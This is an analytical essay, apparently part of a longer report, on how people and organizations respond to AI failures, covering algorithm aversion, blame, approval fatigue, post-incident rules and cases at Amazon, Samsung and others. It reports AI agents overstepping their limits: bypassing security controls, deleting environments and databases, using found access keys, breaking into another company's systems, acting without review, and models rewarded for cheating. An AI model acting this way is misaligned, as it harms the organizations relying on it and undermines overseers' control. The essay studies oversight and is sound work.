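The two sets of findings are largely compatible. Neither Logg and colleagues' participants nor the groups that mostly chose the model in the 2015 experiments had seen the algorithm fail. People may start out with considerable faith in an algorithm and lose it when they see errors. However, Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment in which people continued to prefer a computer system's advice after seeing it err.

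Two of their other results matter more for organizations. The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals, who made forecasts regularly, also relied less on the algorithm than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. The people who decide how much autonomy an AI system gets are often experts in the work it does. They may be quicker than a newcomer to spot a real fault, but also more likely to undervalue the system.

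*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combines 440 measurements from experiments with 76,142 participants over two decades. It finds a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and concludes that the effect depends heavily on context, is changing quickly, and often results from how researchers study it. An average this small can include strong reactions both for and against AI.

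*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) proposes that people prefer AI when they consider it more capable than a human and see no need for the decision to take account of them as individuals. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI*, people are averse to AI if either condition is not met. MIT Sloan (2025) gives forecasting stock trends as a case where people readily turn to AI. A publicized failure could make an AI system seem less capable than a human, even if its overall record is better.

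The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* describes a meta-analysis in which people strongly preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but less so when they were only evaluating advice as bystanders. A general opinion survey may therefore underestimate how reluctant a manager will be to approve an AI system's continued use after an incident.

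None of this research suggests that aversion is a fixed part of human psychology. In some experiments, people judged an algorithm's error much less harshly after learning that algorithms normally did that kind of work. If the same is true of AI agents, people may react less strongly to a failure in a familiar use, such as writing code, than to an equally serious failure in a new one.

### Reading about a failure and living through one

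Most of these experiments asked people to react to algorithms they had only just encountered, but Mittal and colleagues studied people who already worked with AI agents. In July and August 2026, they described five kinds of failure to each of 73 participants. For each kind, participants reported whether they had experienced it, then rated how serious it was and how willing they would be to delegate again.

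This produced 365 ratings. In 187, the participant had experienced the kind of failure described. In 114, the participant had not experienced it but thought it could happen, and in 64 they thought it implausible. On scales from 1 to 5, people who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less serious than people who only found it plausible, and were 0.87 points more willing to delegate again. The differences were slightly larger in comparison with people who found the failure implausible. Mittal and colleagues adjusted for some participants giving higher ratings than others and some failures being worse than others.

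Experienced users may be calmer about failures because they know how to repair the damage. One participant described an agent that made more changes than requested. The participant discarded all the changes, redid the work by hand, and from then on checked every change before accepting it, but rated the failure as only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again. That could be a sensible judgement from someone who has learned to contain the problem, or the participant could have become too used to cleaning up after the agent to notice the effort involved.

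Mittal and colleagues connect their result to the description-experience gap, which is the tendency to give a rare risk more weight after reading about it than after learning about it from experience. This happens partly because most people have never experienced the rare event.

The invoice agent from the previous section failed 20 times in 200,000 payments. If 100 employees had each supervised 2,000 of those payments and the failures occurred at random, about 82 employees would never have seen one, and they might think the agent practically never fails. About 16 would have seen exactly one, an observed failure rate of 1 in 2,000, which is five times the true rate of 1 in 10,000. The company can find the true rate only by combining everyone's records.

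An executive who reads a detailed report of one failed payment learns what can go wrong but not how often, because the report probably doesn't mention the other payments. This could lead to a familiar argument after an incident, in which executives want to restrict an agent and the staff who use it every day think the executives are overreacting.

The staff are more likely to be right about common failures, which they have seen many times and know how to fix, but they are less reliable on rare and serious ones. In Mittal and colleagues' survey, only 5 of the 17 people who rated agents bypassing security controls had experienced it, and only 1 of the 14 who rated agents exposing private information had. An executive who has read about such a case at another company may be worried about something the staff have avoided only by luck. It would help to tell executives how many tasks the agents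 handled for each incident, and to give staff detailed accounts of rare failures at other organizations.

Asking staff which failures they remember can't replace keeping records, because memory is a poor guide to how common failures are. Mittal and colleagues' participants recalled only 14 of the 23 kinds of failure before they read any descriptions, although each kind had happened to at least one of them.

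The difference between experienced and inexperienced users also needs careful interpretation because the sample was small, the answers were self-reported, and nearly half of the participants were software engineers. More importantly, the researchers recruited people who already delegated tasks to agents. Anyone who had given up on agents after a terrible failure would probably not have taken part. If the people who keep using agents are those whose failures were bearable, experience would appear to make people more forgiving even if it did not.

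Another difficulty is that Mittal and colleagues could not ensure that both groups faced the same risk, as researchers do in a standard experiment on the description-experience gap. Their experienced users may have been thinking of milder failures than the ones in the descriptions. The survey is good evidence that current users and people imagining a failure disagree, but much weaker evidence that experience causes the disagreement.

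### Acting without permission

People also react differently depending on what an AI agent did. Students in a study by Pochampally and colleagues felt "delegation regret" when an agent emailed a professor without showing them the message first. Their trust was markedly lower only for that task, and averaged between 3.80 and 3.95 out of 5 for each of the other four, which included finding a deadline and planning a schedule. Losing trust only in the kind of action that went wrong is roughly what a well-calibrated user should do.

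Some of the students held the agent to a standard they hadn't stated. One had told it to send the email once it was written, but thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. Smaller surprises bothered them too. Eight of the 20 commented that the agent had saved a schedule as a file without warning, although the schedule was useful.

The quality of the work may explain part of the drop in trust. The students rated the email 3.70 for success, while the other four tasks scored at least 4.30. They used a test account and made-up documents, so they had little to lose. A real email to a real employer might have provoked a much stronger reaction.

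Even so, Mittal and colleagues found a similar pattern in their survey. People were least willing to delegate again after an agent bypassed a security control, with willingness averaging 2.14 out of 5. People seem to forgive an agent more easily for doing a permitted task badly than for doing something it had no permission to do.

An unauthorized action can be important evidence even if it does no harm, because an agent that ignores one limit may ignore others. But focusing on unauthorized actions could lead an organization to neglect failures in which the agent stays within its permissions. For example, if an agent wastes thousands of dollars by running all night without making progress, its managers may feel less urge to restrict it because it has broken no rule.

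After the experiment, 18 of the 20 students considered the agent riskier than an ordinary chatbot, but none ruled out using it. Nine would limit it to low-risk personal tasks, and 15 asked for better previews of what it was about to do.

Experiments on algorithm aversion have found similar results. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its forecasts, even slightly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) suggests that users feel more in control when they can adjust an algorithm's output, because they feel able to correct its errors. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) combines 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion and finds that they help only a little, with an average effect of 0.23.

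If a sense of control is enough to make people comfortable, they may accept an approval step that catches very few errors. After an incident, a manager who has to click "approve" before each payment may feel much safer, even if they don't have time to check the account number.

### When the person takes the blame

An approval step also adds a person who can share the blame when something goes wrong. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) studied how people divide blame between humans and machines. Participants read about cars that had killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could take over, and either driver could be a human or a machine.

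In some stories, only one of the two drivers made a mistake. The main driver was steering safely past a pedestrian when the second driver took over and swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed the second driver, and they did so about as much when it was a machine as when it was a human (average ratings of 50 and 53, where a higher number means more blame). Awad and colleagues had thought people might judge the machine more harshly, based on research on algorithm aversion. People may lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person without blaming it more.

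In other stories, both drivers made a mistake, the main driver by heading towards the pedestrian and the second driver by failing to step in. When one driver was human and the other a machine, participants blamed the human more, by about 17 points in the first study and 13 in the second.

When a machine was the main driver, participants blamed it less if a human, rather than another machine, was supposed to step in. Its blame rating was 57 with a human backup and 68 with a machine backup, although it made the same mistake in both cases. Participants considered humans and machines equally competent, so lower expectations of the machine don't explain the difference.

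Awad and colleagues compare this with a fatal crash in May 2016, when neither the driver of a Tesla nor its Autopilot system braked for a truck crossing the road. News coverage focused on the driver, and a rumor spread that he had been watching a *Harry Potter* film. Investigators later found no evidence for the rumor. Awad and colleagues warn that the public may react too weakly to faults in cars that share control with a human.

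The effect disappeared in a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. The participants also judged short, invented stories, whereas an organization investigating its own incident has logs and engineers who can trace the cause. But the organization also has a financial reason to prefer to blame an employee, since retraining one person usually costs less than withdrawing a system that saves money every day.

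Similarly, in Amazon's account of its March 2026 incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI agent had based on an outdated page. An organization that concludes the engineer should have known better may leave the page and the agent unchanged. The same can happen when a company responds to a misdirected payment by requiring a clerk to approve every payment. The next time the agent picks the wrong account, the clerk will have approved it, and the company may give the clerk more training while the agent keeps making the same mistake.

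## How an organization turns an incident into new limits on AI

After an incident, someone usually investigates and settles on a cause, managers choose a response, and someone turns that response into a rule. A company that blames a clerk for a misdirected payment will write a different rule from one that blames the AI agent that chose the account. A mistake at one step carries over into the next, so staff can follow the new rule perfectly and still leave the company open to the same failure.

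### What organizations do after an incident

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) studied how organizations and others respond to AI failures, using 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents and one news article per entry. A language model read each article and listed what people or organizations reportedly did after the incident. It found no response in 2,803 articles and sorted the responses in 6,893 of the remaining entries into 32 types, with up to five types per entry.

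A manager's main options fit into this taxonomy roughly as follows.

| Response | What it changes | Closest type in the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend | Turns off a system or feature | System and feature restrictions |
| Narrow access | Limits where people use the AI, or what it can reach | Usage and access limitations |
| Require approval | Makes a person agree before the AI acts | None of its own |
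| Isolate | Keeps the AI away from live systems | Incident response and recovery |
| Monitor | Tries to catch mistakes sooner | Post-deployment monitoring |
| Retrain staff | Changes how people use the AI | Training and supportive measures |
| Deny | Changes nothing about the AI | Denial and defensive-based actions |

The first two types in the table are the taxonomy's restrictions. They appear in 19.5 to 25.2 percent of classified entries, depending on the database, while denial appears in 3.3 to 4.4 percent. Investigations are more common, at 30.1 to 42.8 percent. Only about 14 to 18 percent of all entries, including articles that mention no response, include a restriction, so most publicized AI failures don't lead to a publicized cut in what AI may do.

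However, the taxonomy records what articles reported, not whether an organization kept its promise or whether the response worked. It also covers only what became public, and while lawsuits often make the news, a company quietly revoking an agent's password does not. Denial is probably undercounted, because organizations that stay silent rarely give journalists anything to write about.

The labels miss some restrictions too. After the technology news site CNET published AI-written articles with factual errors, its parent company paused such articles at CNET and other sites. Neither of the two entries on the case received a restriction label. The pause may have been short, since CNET told staff in January that it would stop using AI to write articles and was reportedly preparing to start again in February.

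Some organizations respond by punishing a person rather than restricting the AI. Popchanovska and colleagues examined five entries about lawyers who had submitted court filings citing cases invented by AI. Courts fined or sanctioned lawyers, and a Utah firm dismissed the law clerk who had prepared its filing, but none of the entries reports a restriction on the AI tool.

Some organizations deny responsibility for a fault while correcting it, so a public denial doesn't reliably show what an organization changes internally. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about refunds, the airline argued before a tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. Air Canada had also said it would update the chatbot.

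### Why control moves upward

Managers often choose a response under pressure, which may affect their choice. In 1981, the organizational researchers Staw, Sandelands and Dutton proposed the theory of threat rigidity, which Psych Safety summarizes in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*. According to the theory, when something threatens an organization's vital interests, people narrow their attention and use fewer sources of information, while decisions move up the hierarchy to fewer people. Both changes push the organization towards the response it knows best.

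Under threat rigidity, a few executives would decide how to respond to an AI failure, consulting fewer people than usual and choosing a familiar safeguard, such as requiring a senior employee's signature. They may not ask the staff who use the agent every day and know a good deal about which tasks it does badly.

The theory predicts that people will unite if they think a threat comes from outside and expect to overcome it. If they blame the organization's own shortcomings, or don't expect to succeed, it predicts that they will instead disagree more openly and leaders will lose some control. The cause an organization settles on could therefore affect who chooses the response. A company that blames a supplier's faulty model may unite behind its executives, while one that blames its own careless setup may start to argue about who approved it.

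Staw and colleagues thought that rigidity, or sticking to a familiar response, may be right when conditions have changed only a little but becomes dangerous when they have changed so much that past experience no longer applies. Requiring a second person to check new code, for example, is a good habit that software companies developed for human programmers. It should work about as well for an AI that writes code at a similar pace and makes similar mistakes, but it will work much less well for an agent that takes hundreds of actions an hour.

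The evidence for the theory is limited. Staw and colleagues built it from earlier research instead of testing it on new data, and much of their evidence about individuals dates from the 1940s and 1950s. A senior reviewer may be the best person to catch a serious error, so moving a decision upward doesn't prove that an organization is reacting badly. A more worrying sign is that the people who made the decision never looked at the agent's logs or spoke to its users.

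### A new prohibition for every incident

The easiest rule to write after an incident is one that forbids what just happened. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, describe a "learning gap" in organizations that respond this way. Each incident adds a prohibition, a guardrail or an instruction to pass similar cases to a human, but nobody revises the assumptions behind the original decision. Li and Zhao draw on Argyris and Schön's distinction between correcting an action (single-loop learning) and changing the assumptions that led to it (double-loop learning).

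One example is a customer service policy that tells an AI to show empathy to upset customers before discussing a solution. A customer who only wants to know the amount of a refund gets angrier with each expression of sympathy. Managers could decide that empathy was the mistake and forbid it, which would be bad for the next customer who needs it. Or they could decide that the AI misjudged what the customer needed and tell it to find that out first, which would help in many situations that haven't come up yet.

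To tell whether a new prohibition is enough, Li and Zhao suggest asking whether the organization can explain the failure using factors it already considers. Suppose a company requires approval for invoice payments above $20,000, and its agent sends $19,000 to the wrong account. If the size of the payment was the problem, the company can lower the limit. But if the agent went wrong because the supplier's bank details had changed the day before, a lower limit will add a lot of work and still miss the next small payment to a changed account. The company needs a rule about changed bank details, a factor it hadn't considered before.

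The limit adopted after the false police tip in Philadelphia could likewise have been narrow or broad. Adding web form submissions to the model's list of prohibited actions would have prevented the tip, but not an invented message on a public forum. An instruction to avoid any action that affects people outside the company would cover both. Turning off live internet access, as Anthropic did, also covers both, but it blocks harmless uses too.

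*Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports Amazon security engineer Eric Brandwine's description of agents that fixate on a destructive method, such as deleting a database to upgrade it. He said Amazon got much better results when it explained to the agent why this would cause an outage than when it only forbade the action. This is one executive's account, not a controlled experiment, and an agent that understands the reason may still misjudge a case. An organization that must not lose a database should therefore explain the danger and also withhold permission to delete it.

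Li and Zhao's argument is conceptual, so it doesn't show how often organizations fall into this gap. They also point out a difficulty with their proposal. Learning from failures requires honest accounts, but staff may hide their mistakes if the organization keeps a permanent record of who made each one.

### How a disputed cause shaped Amazon's response

Amazon had two groups of disputed failures within about four months. The first involved its cloud computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* cites a *Financial Times* report on an outage in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and it reportedly decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in.

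Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The disruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident entirely false.

Both accounts can be true, because an agent can choose a destructive action after an engineer has given it too much access. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the AI tools had the same permissions as a human operator, and AWS did not require a second person to review their changes until after the incidents. Amazon denied that AI was the cause, but confirmed that it had added mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. That requirement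 also limits what an AI tool can do alone.

The second group of failures, on Amazon's retail website in March 2026, led to a sharper dispute. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports four serious incidents in one week. The *Financial Times* saw two versions of an internal document prepared for a meeting about them. The first named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but someone removed that reference before the meeting. In documents obtained by CNBC, Dave Treadwell, the executive who runs the retail site's infrastructure, wrote that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established. He planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the site.

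The newspaper also reported that senior engineers must sign off on AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denied this. Amazon said that only one incident, the one with the outdated wiki page, involved an AI tool, and that even then the real cause was that its systems had let one engineer's error spread too far.

Later reports described a different measure, a 90-day "code safety reset". According to NDTV, which cites *Business Insider*, the reset applied to 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, and engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes the reset as a temporary measure to give Amazon time to build longer-term safeguards.

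The reset may explain how Amazon and the newspaper could both believe they were right. The reported sign-off rule applied to changes made with AI, while the reset applied to changes to particular systems, whatever tool the engineer used. Amazon could, for example, require two reviews for every change to its payment systems and still truthfully say that it had no special rule for users of AI. But the newspaper may instead have described a plan that Amazon dropped.

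Each explanation of the failures leads to a different correction.

| If the cause was | A fitting correction | What Amazon reportedly did |
|---|---|---|
| Too much access to live systems | Narrow the access and review its use | Required peer review for production access (confirmed) |
| An outdated wiki page | Correct the page and check for others | Updated its internal guidance (confirmed) |
| Mistakes in AI-assisted changes | Review those changes more strictly | Required senior sign-off (denied) |
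| Too few checks on critical systems | Review every change to those systems | Required two reviews for 90 days (reported from internal documents) |

When the cause of an incident is uncertain, a rule based on the importance of the system has a clear advantage over a rule for AI-assisted changes. It catches a dangerous change to the checkout page whether a person or an AI wrote it, and it doesn't restrict AI-assisted work on less important systems. A rule for AI-assisted changes would miss human errors and give engineers a reason to hide their use of AI. But it would be the better rule if AI-assisted changes failed more often than other changes across the whole company.

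Outsiders can't tell whether incidents at Amazon are more common with AI tools. Amazon has said it has seen no compelling evidence that they are, but it has released no data that would let anyone check, according to Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*. It would be useful to compare the number of serious incidents per thousand AI-assisted changes with the same figure for other changes.

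Amazon still encouraged its engineers to use AI after whatever limits it introduced in March. In October 2026, it published *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, in which Terkowitz (2026) introduces a memo to the company's software engineers. The memo predicts that AI will be central to software engineering and urges engineers who don't yet use it daily to start as soon as possible. It also tells them to judge their work by its long-term results and warns that targets for AI use or for the amount of code written could do harm.

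The causes of the February 2026 strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, are also disputed. Press reports citing US officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to *Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Palantir, whose AI-enabled Maven system helped the US military strike targets in the war, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outlook India* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

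### Asking a person to approve each action

Requiring approval appeals to managers because it lets the AI keep working while a person has the final say. But people rarely refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97 percent of requests for permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an earlier figure of 93 percent. Only 47.7 percent of the software practitioners surveyed for that paper believed they read such requests carefully, and one said there was no way to go through them all.

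A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because most commands are harmless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 percent. The share of dangerous commands that reviewers catch is a better measure of their care.

To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks with an agent. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary one in a permission request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. They caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after answering 50 or more requests. "Auto mode", in which an automated check decides whether a command is safe, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

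Using the testers and the automated check together would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to only 943, because the testers caught just 6 that the check missed.

Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used it to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where mistakes could not damage anything of their own, so they may have been less careful than an engineer working on a real payment system. These are good reasons to doubt the exact figures, but weaker reasons to doubt the decline during a session, because the testers had as little at stake at the beginning as at the end.

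Researchers have found similar signs of habituation, in which people pay less attention to something the more often they see it, in real software projects. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second half. The average number of comments fell by 22 percent between the earliest and latest tenths of their reviews.

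Habituation is a likely explanation for the reviewers' growing trust in the agents. Approval rose much more with a reviewer's own experience than with the date, whereas an improvement in the agents should have affected new and experienced reviewers alike. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything. But better code would also earn more approvals and need fewer comments, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly, so some of the extra trust may have been deserved.

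Too many approval requests can also lead people to stop reviewing them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, users approved actions automatically because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't give them enough information to decide. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the user can't see what the script will do. Anthropic also found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. A company that responds to an incident by adding requests could therefore end up with less review.

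The figures also allow an estimate of what an approval step is worth. The invoice agent from earlier sections makes 1 error in 10,000 payments, and each error costs $20,000, so the expected loss is $2 per payment. If a clerk who approves every payment catches 13.6 percent of the errors, the check saves about 27 cents per payment. At a wage of $30 an hour, that pays for about half a minute of the clerk's time. If the clerk becomes less attentive and catches only 5 percent, the check saves 10 cents per payment, which pays for 12 seconds.

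Now suppose that nearly all the errors occur in payments to accounts the company has never paid before, and that such payments make up 2 percent of the total. The expected loss on each of them is about $100. A two-minute call from a clerk to the supplier costs $1, so it is worth making even if calls prevent only half of the errors. The clerk also makes 20 calls a day instead of approving 1,000 payments, so their attention is much less likely to lapse.

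People seem to review more actively when the decision is larger. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents for approval, but only 3 percent of its individual requests. Some plan rejections probably reflect taste rather than safety, but they show that users read the plans. Experienced users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). They may have stopped checking every step so that they can watch for signs of trouble.

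Isolation can also reduce the number of approval requests. Some practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* let an agent act freely inside a sandbox, a closed workspace, and require approval only for access to anything outside it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but a lot of work to maintain, since someone has to configure each new capability.

An automated check that misses one type of dangerous command will probably miss it in every session. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports that Brandwine, the Amazon engineer, told *The Register* that human approval is not necessarily the gold standard. Amazon prefers to give each agent its own identity and narrow permissions, and to hold the person who deployed it responsible for what it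 does. Hembree points out that Amazon sells AI services and would benefit if customers stopped paying people to approve every action. Amazon's response to its own outages suggests a sensible compromise, in which a second engineer reviews occasional changes to critical systems. This is much easier than approving every command.

### Banning the tool

A ban is simpler to announce than an approval rule and doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. In May 2023, Bloomberg reported that Samsung had banned ChatGPT and similar tools from its internal networks and company-owned devices. Employees had pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT, and Samsung worried that it could not retrieve or delete data stored on another company's servers.

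Samsung's chatbot ban addressed a real danger, because anything an employee typed into the chatbot left the company. But the ban also covered questions that contained nothing confidential, and staff could get around it by using their own phones. Samsung said the ban was temporary while it worked on a safer way to use such tools.

Other companies set similar limits, though not all were copying Samsung. *The Wall Street Journal* reported later in May 2023 that Apple had restricted ChatGPT and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot for some employees. JPMorgan Chase and several other banks had already limited ChatGPT in February, before Samsung's leak. The leak gave cautious companies a memorable example of a risk that many of them were already concerned about.

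Several of these companies later brought the technology back under their own control. Samsung introduced its own AI model, Gauss, in November 2023 and used it internally. In 2024, JPMorgan began giving employees access to outside companies' language models through its own system. Both companies used a form of isolation, which addresses the leak more precisely than a ban does. They probably could not have set it up in the first week, so a short ban was a reasonable way to gain time.

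Public bodies have also withdrawn automated systems, often for reasons other than one vivid failure. In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab examined 61 systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled, including tools for detecting welfare fraud, predicting crime and identifying children at risk. The reasons included doubts about whether the systems worked, legal challenges, critical news coverage, and opposition from community groups and politicians. Often several of these reasons applied to the same system.

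An agency that cancels a system because its own tests show that it doesn't work is not over-correcting, even if it does so in the same month as a scandal. It may even have waited too long. Redden and colleagues selected only systems that public bodies had already withdrawn, so their study can't show how many equally poor systems stayed in use because nobody sued or wrote about them.

Legal pressure can also lead an organization to drop a system before anyone has established what was wrong with it. Campaigners began a court challenge to an algorithm that Britain's Home Office used to sort visa applicants partly by nationality. The Home Office stopped using it in 2020, before the hearing, so the officials who designed its replacement had no ruling on which parts were unlawful.

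## How one organization's failure changes what others allow

An organization may also limit its AI systems because of a failure at another organization. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during an internal test. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar failures, and it stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day it found signs of some. How strongly other organizations should react depends on how much one AI system's failure reveals about another, and people tend to assume that it reveals a great deal.

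### Judging other systems by the one that failed

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung gave that name to the tendency to generalize one AI system's failure to other AI systems more readily than one person's failure to other people. The researchers ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants and recorded their plan for each study before collecting the data.

In one study, participants read a news article about a woman with cerebral palsy. Arkansas had cut her home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had calculated the new hours, and half read that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm (or another person) working for Kentucky was to make wrong calculations too. Three more studies used the same design with other public services.

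| Participants | Service | Expected error, algorithm | Expected error, person | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 online workers | Disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| 300 people representative of the US | Social Security | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| 202 people with a technical background | Fraud checks | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| 502 online workers | Unemployment benefits | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |

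An effect size of 0.35 means the two groups' average ratings were 0.35 standard deviations apart. About 60 percent of the time, someone who had read about an algorithm would give a higher rating than someone who had read about a person, so the two groups overlapped a lot. People who worked in technology generalized about as much as everyone else, and in the unemployment benefits study, scores on a 16-question quiz about AI did not predict who generalized more.

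Longoni and colleagues think people generalize because they see algorithms as all alike. Participants rated algorithms as more similar to one another than they rated people doing the same work (5.60 against 4.46), and this difference accounted statistically for most of the effect. In another study, the effect disappeared when participants read that the failed system belonged to a group whose members had little in common. Two further studies tested whether the effect depends on how uncomfortable people are with new technology, and whether human oversight of the algorithm removes it.

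Participants who had read about a person's mistake also thought another person was fairly likely to make one, so the difference between algorithms and people is one of degree. The first three studies had no group that read about no failure, so part of the gap could reflect a low opinion of algorithms that participants already held. But the effect disappeared when participants were reminded that algorithms vary, and that reminder should not have removed an opinion they already held.

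Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, found something similar in moral judgements. Participants read about an office assistant, described as either a chatbot or a human, who deliberately installed harmful software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind. Comparison groups read about an assistant who installed ordinary software. In the first experiment, with 720 participants, the misconduct lowered people's opinion of all assistants of the same kind, and the effect did not differ significantly between chatbots and humans.

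In the second experiment, with 684 participants, the researchers gave the assistant a name and asked about AIs or humans in general. Participants still thought less of all AIs after one AI's misconduct, but they did not generalize from one human to all humans. The double standard appeared only when the group was very broad. Everyone has met so many people that one bad human assistant reveals almost nothing about humanity, whereas most people have used only a few AI systems.

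Participants in the second experiment judged the named AI less harshly than the named human, even though they thought worse of other AIs because of its behaviour. A company could react the same way after an incident, excusing the system that failed and becoming more suspicious of all the others.

Trust can also fall in a system that is visibly working well. Keller and Rice (2010) had people fly a simulated aircraft while monitoring gauges with several automated aids. When one aid was unreliable, people treated a perfectly reliable aid much as they treated the unreliable one. Keller and Rice call this system-wide trust, as opposed to trust in each component. A company whose invoice agent fails might lose trust in its translation software, even though it can see that the translations are good.

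People generalize more from some failures than from others. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people expect tasks to be as hard for AI as they are for humans. Someone who can't add two small numbers probably can't do algebra, but an AI may do algebra well and still make mistakes that a child would not. A mistake on an easy task is therefore much weaker evidence about an AI's overall ability than about a person's.

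In laboratory experiments, people inferred too much from an AI's failures at tasks humans find easy and from its successes at tasks humans find hard. In a field experiment with a parenting-advice chatbot, users lost more trust after an unhelpful answer that seemed unrelated to their question than after an equally unhelpful one that seemed closer to it. A simple mistake may therefore make other organizations more cautious than a subtle one that reveals a worse problem.

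### When a failure elsewhere is relevant

Longoni and colleagues point out that US agencies buy or build their algorithms separately, so an error in Arkansas reveals little about the software in Kentucky. Two companies that run the same model have much better reason to worry about each other's failures, because copies of a model have the same faults. The companies may also share a supplier, a training method or a way of giving agents access.

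| What the organizations share | What the second one should check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | Whether the failure recurs with its own instructions and tools | Two companies that use the same coding agent |
| A supplier | Whether the supplier made the same mistake in its work for both | AI developers that use the same outside testing company |
| A training method | Whether its own models have learned the same habit | Models that earned rewards for cheating |
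| A way of giving access | Whether its own agents can reach the same things | Access keys left in ordinary files |
| Only the use of AI | Nothing in particular | Two states with separately built benefits software |

An organization that finds a link can usually start by searching its own records, which is much less disruptive than withdrawing a system. After PocketOS lost its database to an agent that had found an access key, another company could search its files for similar keys in an afternoon. If it finds some, it can remove them and leave its agents running. If it can't tell what its agents can reach, it has a better reason to restrict them while it finds out.

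### How caution spreads between organizations

Organizations can learn directly from a failure elsewhere if the one that failed explains what happened. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would disclose unintended behavior by its models. OpenAI published six reports with it, covering the previous six months. Other developers can use reports like these to learn about failures that never made the news and rely less on the most dramatic cases. But the framework is voluntary, and OpenAI decides what to investigate and publish.

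A failure can also damage the reputation of organizations that had nothing to do with it. King, Lenox and Barnett describe a "reputation commons", a reputation that companies in an industry share because outsiders can't easily tell them apart. Barnett and King (2008) found evidence of this in the US chemical industry, where an accident at one company also lowered other companies' share prices. This effect weakened after the industry set up its own safety program, Responsible Care.

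A company that shares a reputation with a rival can protect itself by showing that it is different or by joining its rivals in raising standards. Either approach gives it a reason to change the limits on its AI, even if the rival's failure is no evidence about its own systems.

Customers can put pressure on an organization by refusing to use its AI. Longoni and colleagues found signs that algorithmic transference could make people less inclined to apply for government services. Their evidence comes from hypothetical cases and concerns benefits claimants, whereas business customers can demand specific limits in a contract. Good evidence on what business customers demand after another company's failure is hard to find.

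Insurers can affect the decision without knowing anything about a particular system. Suppose the invoice agent from earlier sections saves $5 per payment, a failure costs $20,000, and insurance covers $15,000 of that. Leaving aside the premium, the company bears $5,000 per failure and can accept up to one failure per 1,000 payments. If the insurer then excludes losses caused by AI, the limit falls to one per 4,000. A company whose agent fails once per 2,000 payments should now withdraw it, although nobody has learned anything new about the agent. That would not be an over-correction, because the agent was already causing an average of $10 in losses per payment to save $5, and the insurer was paying most of those losses.

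Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The exclusions show that insurers had begun to limit cover for AI. But they came before the incidents of that summer and apply to generative AI broadly, so they are weak evidence that insurers react to single failures.

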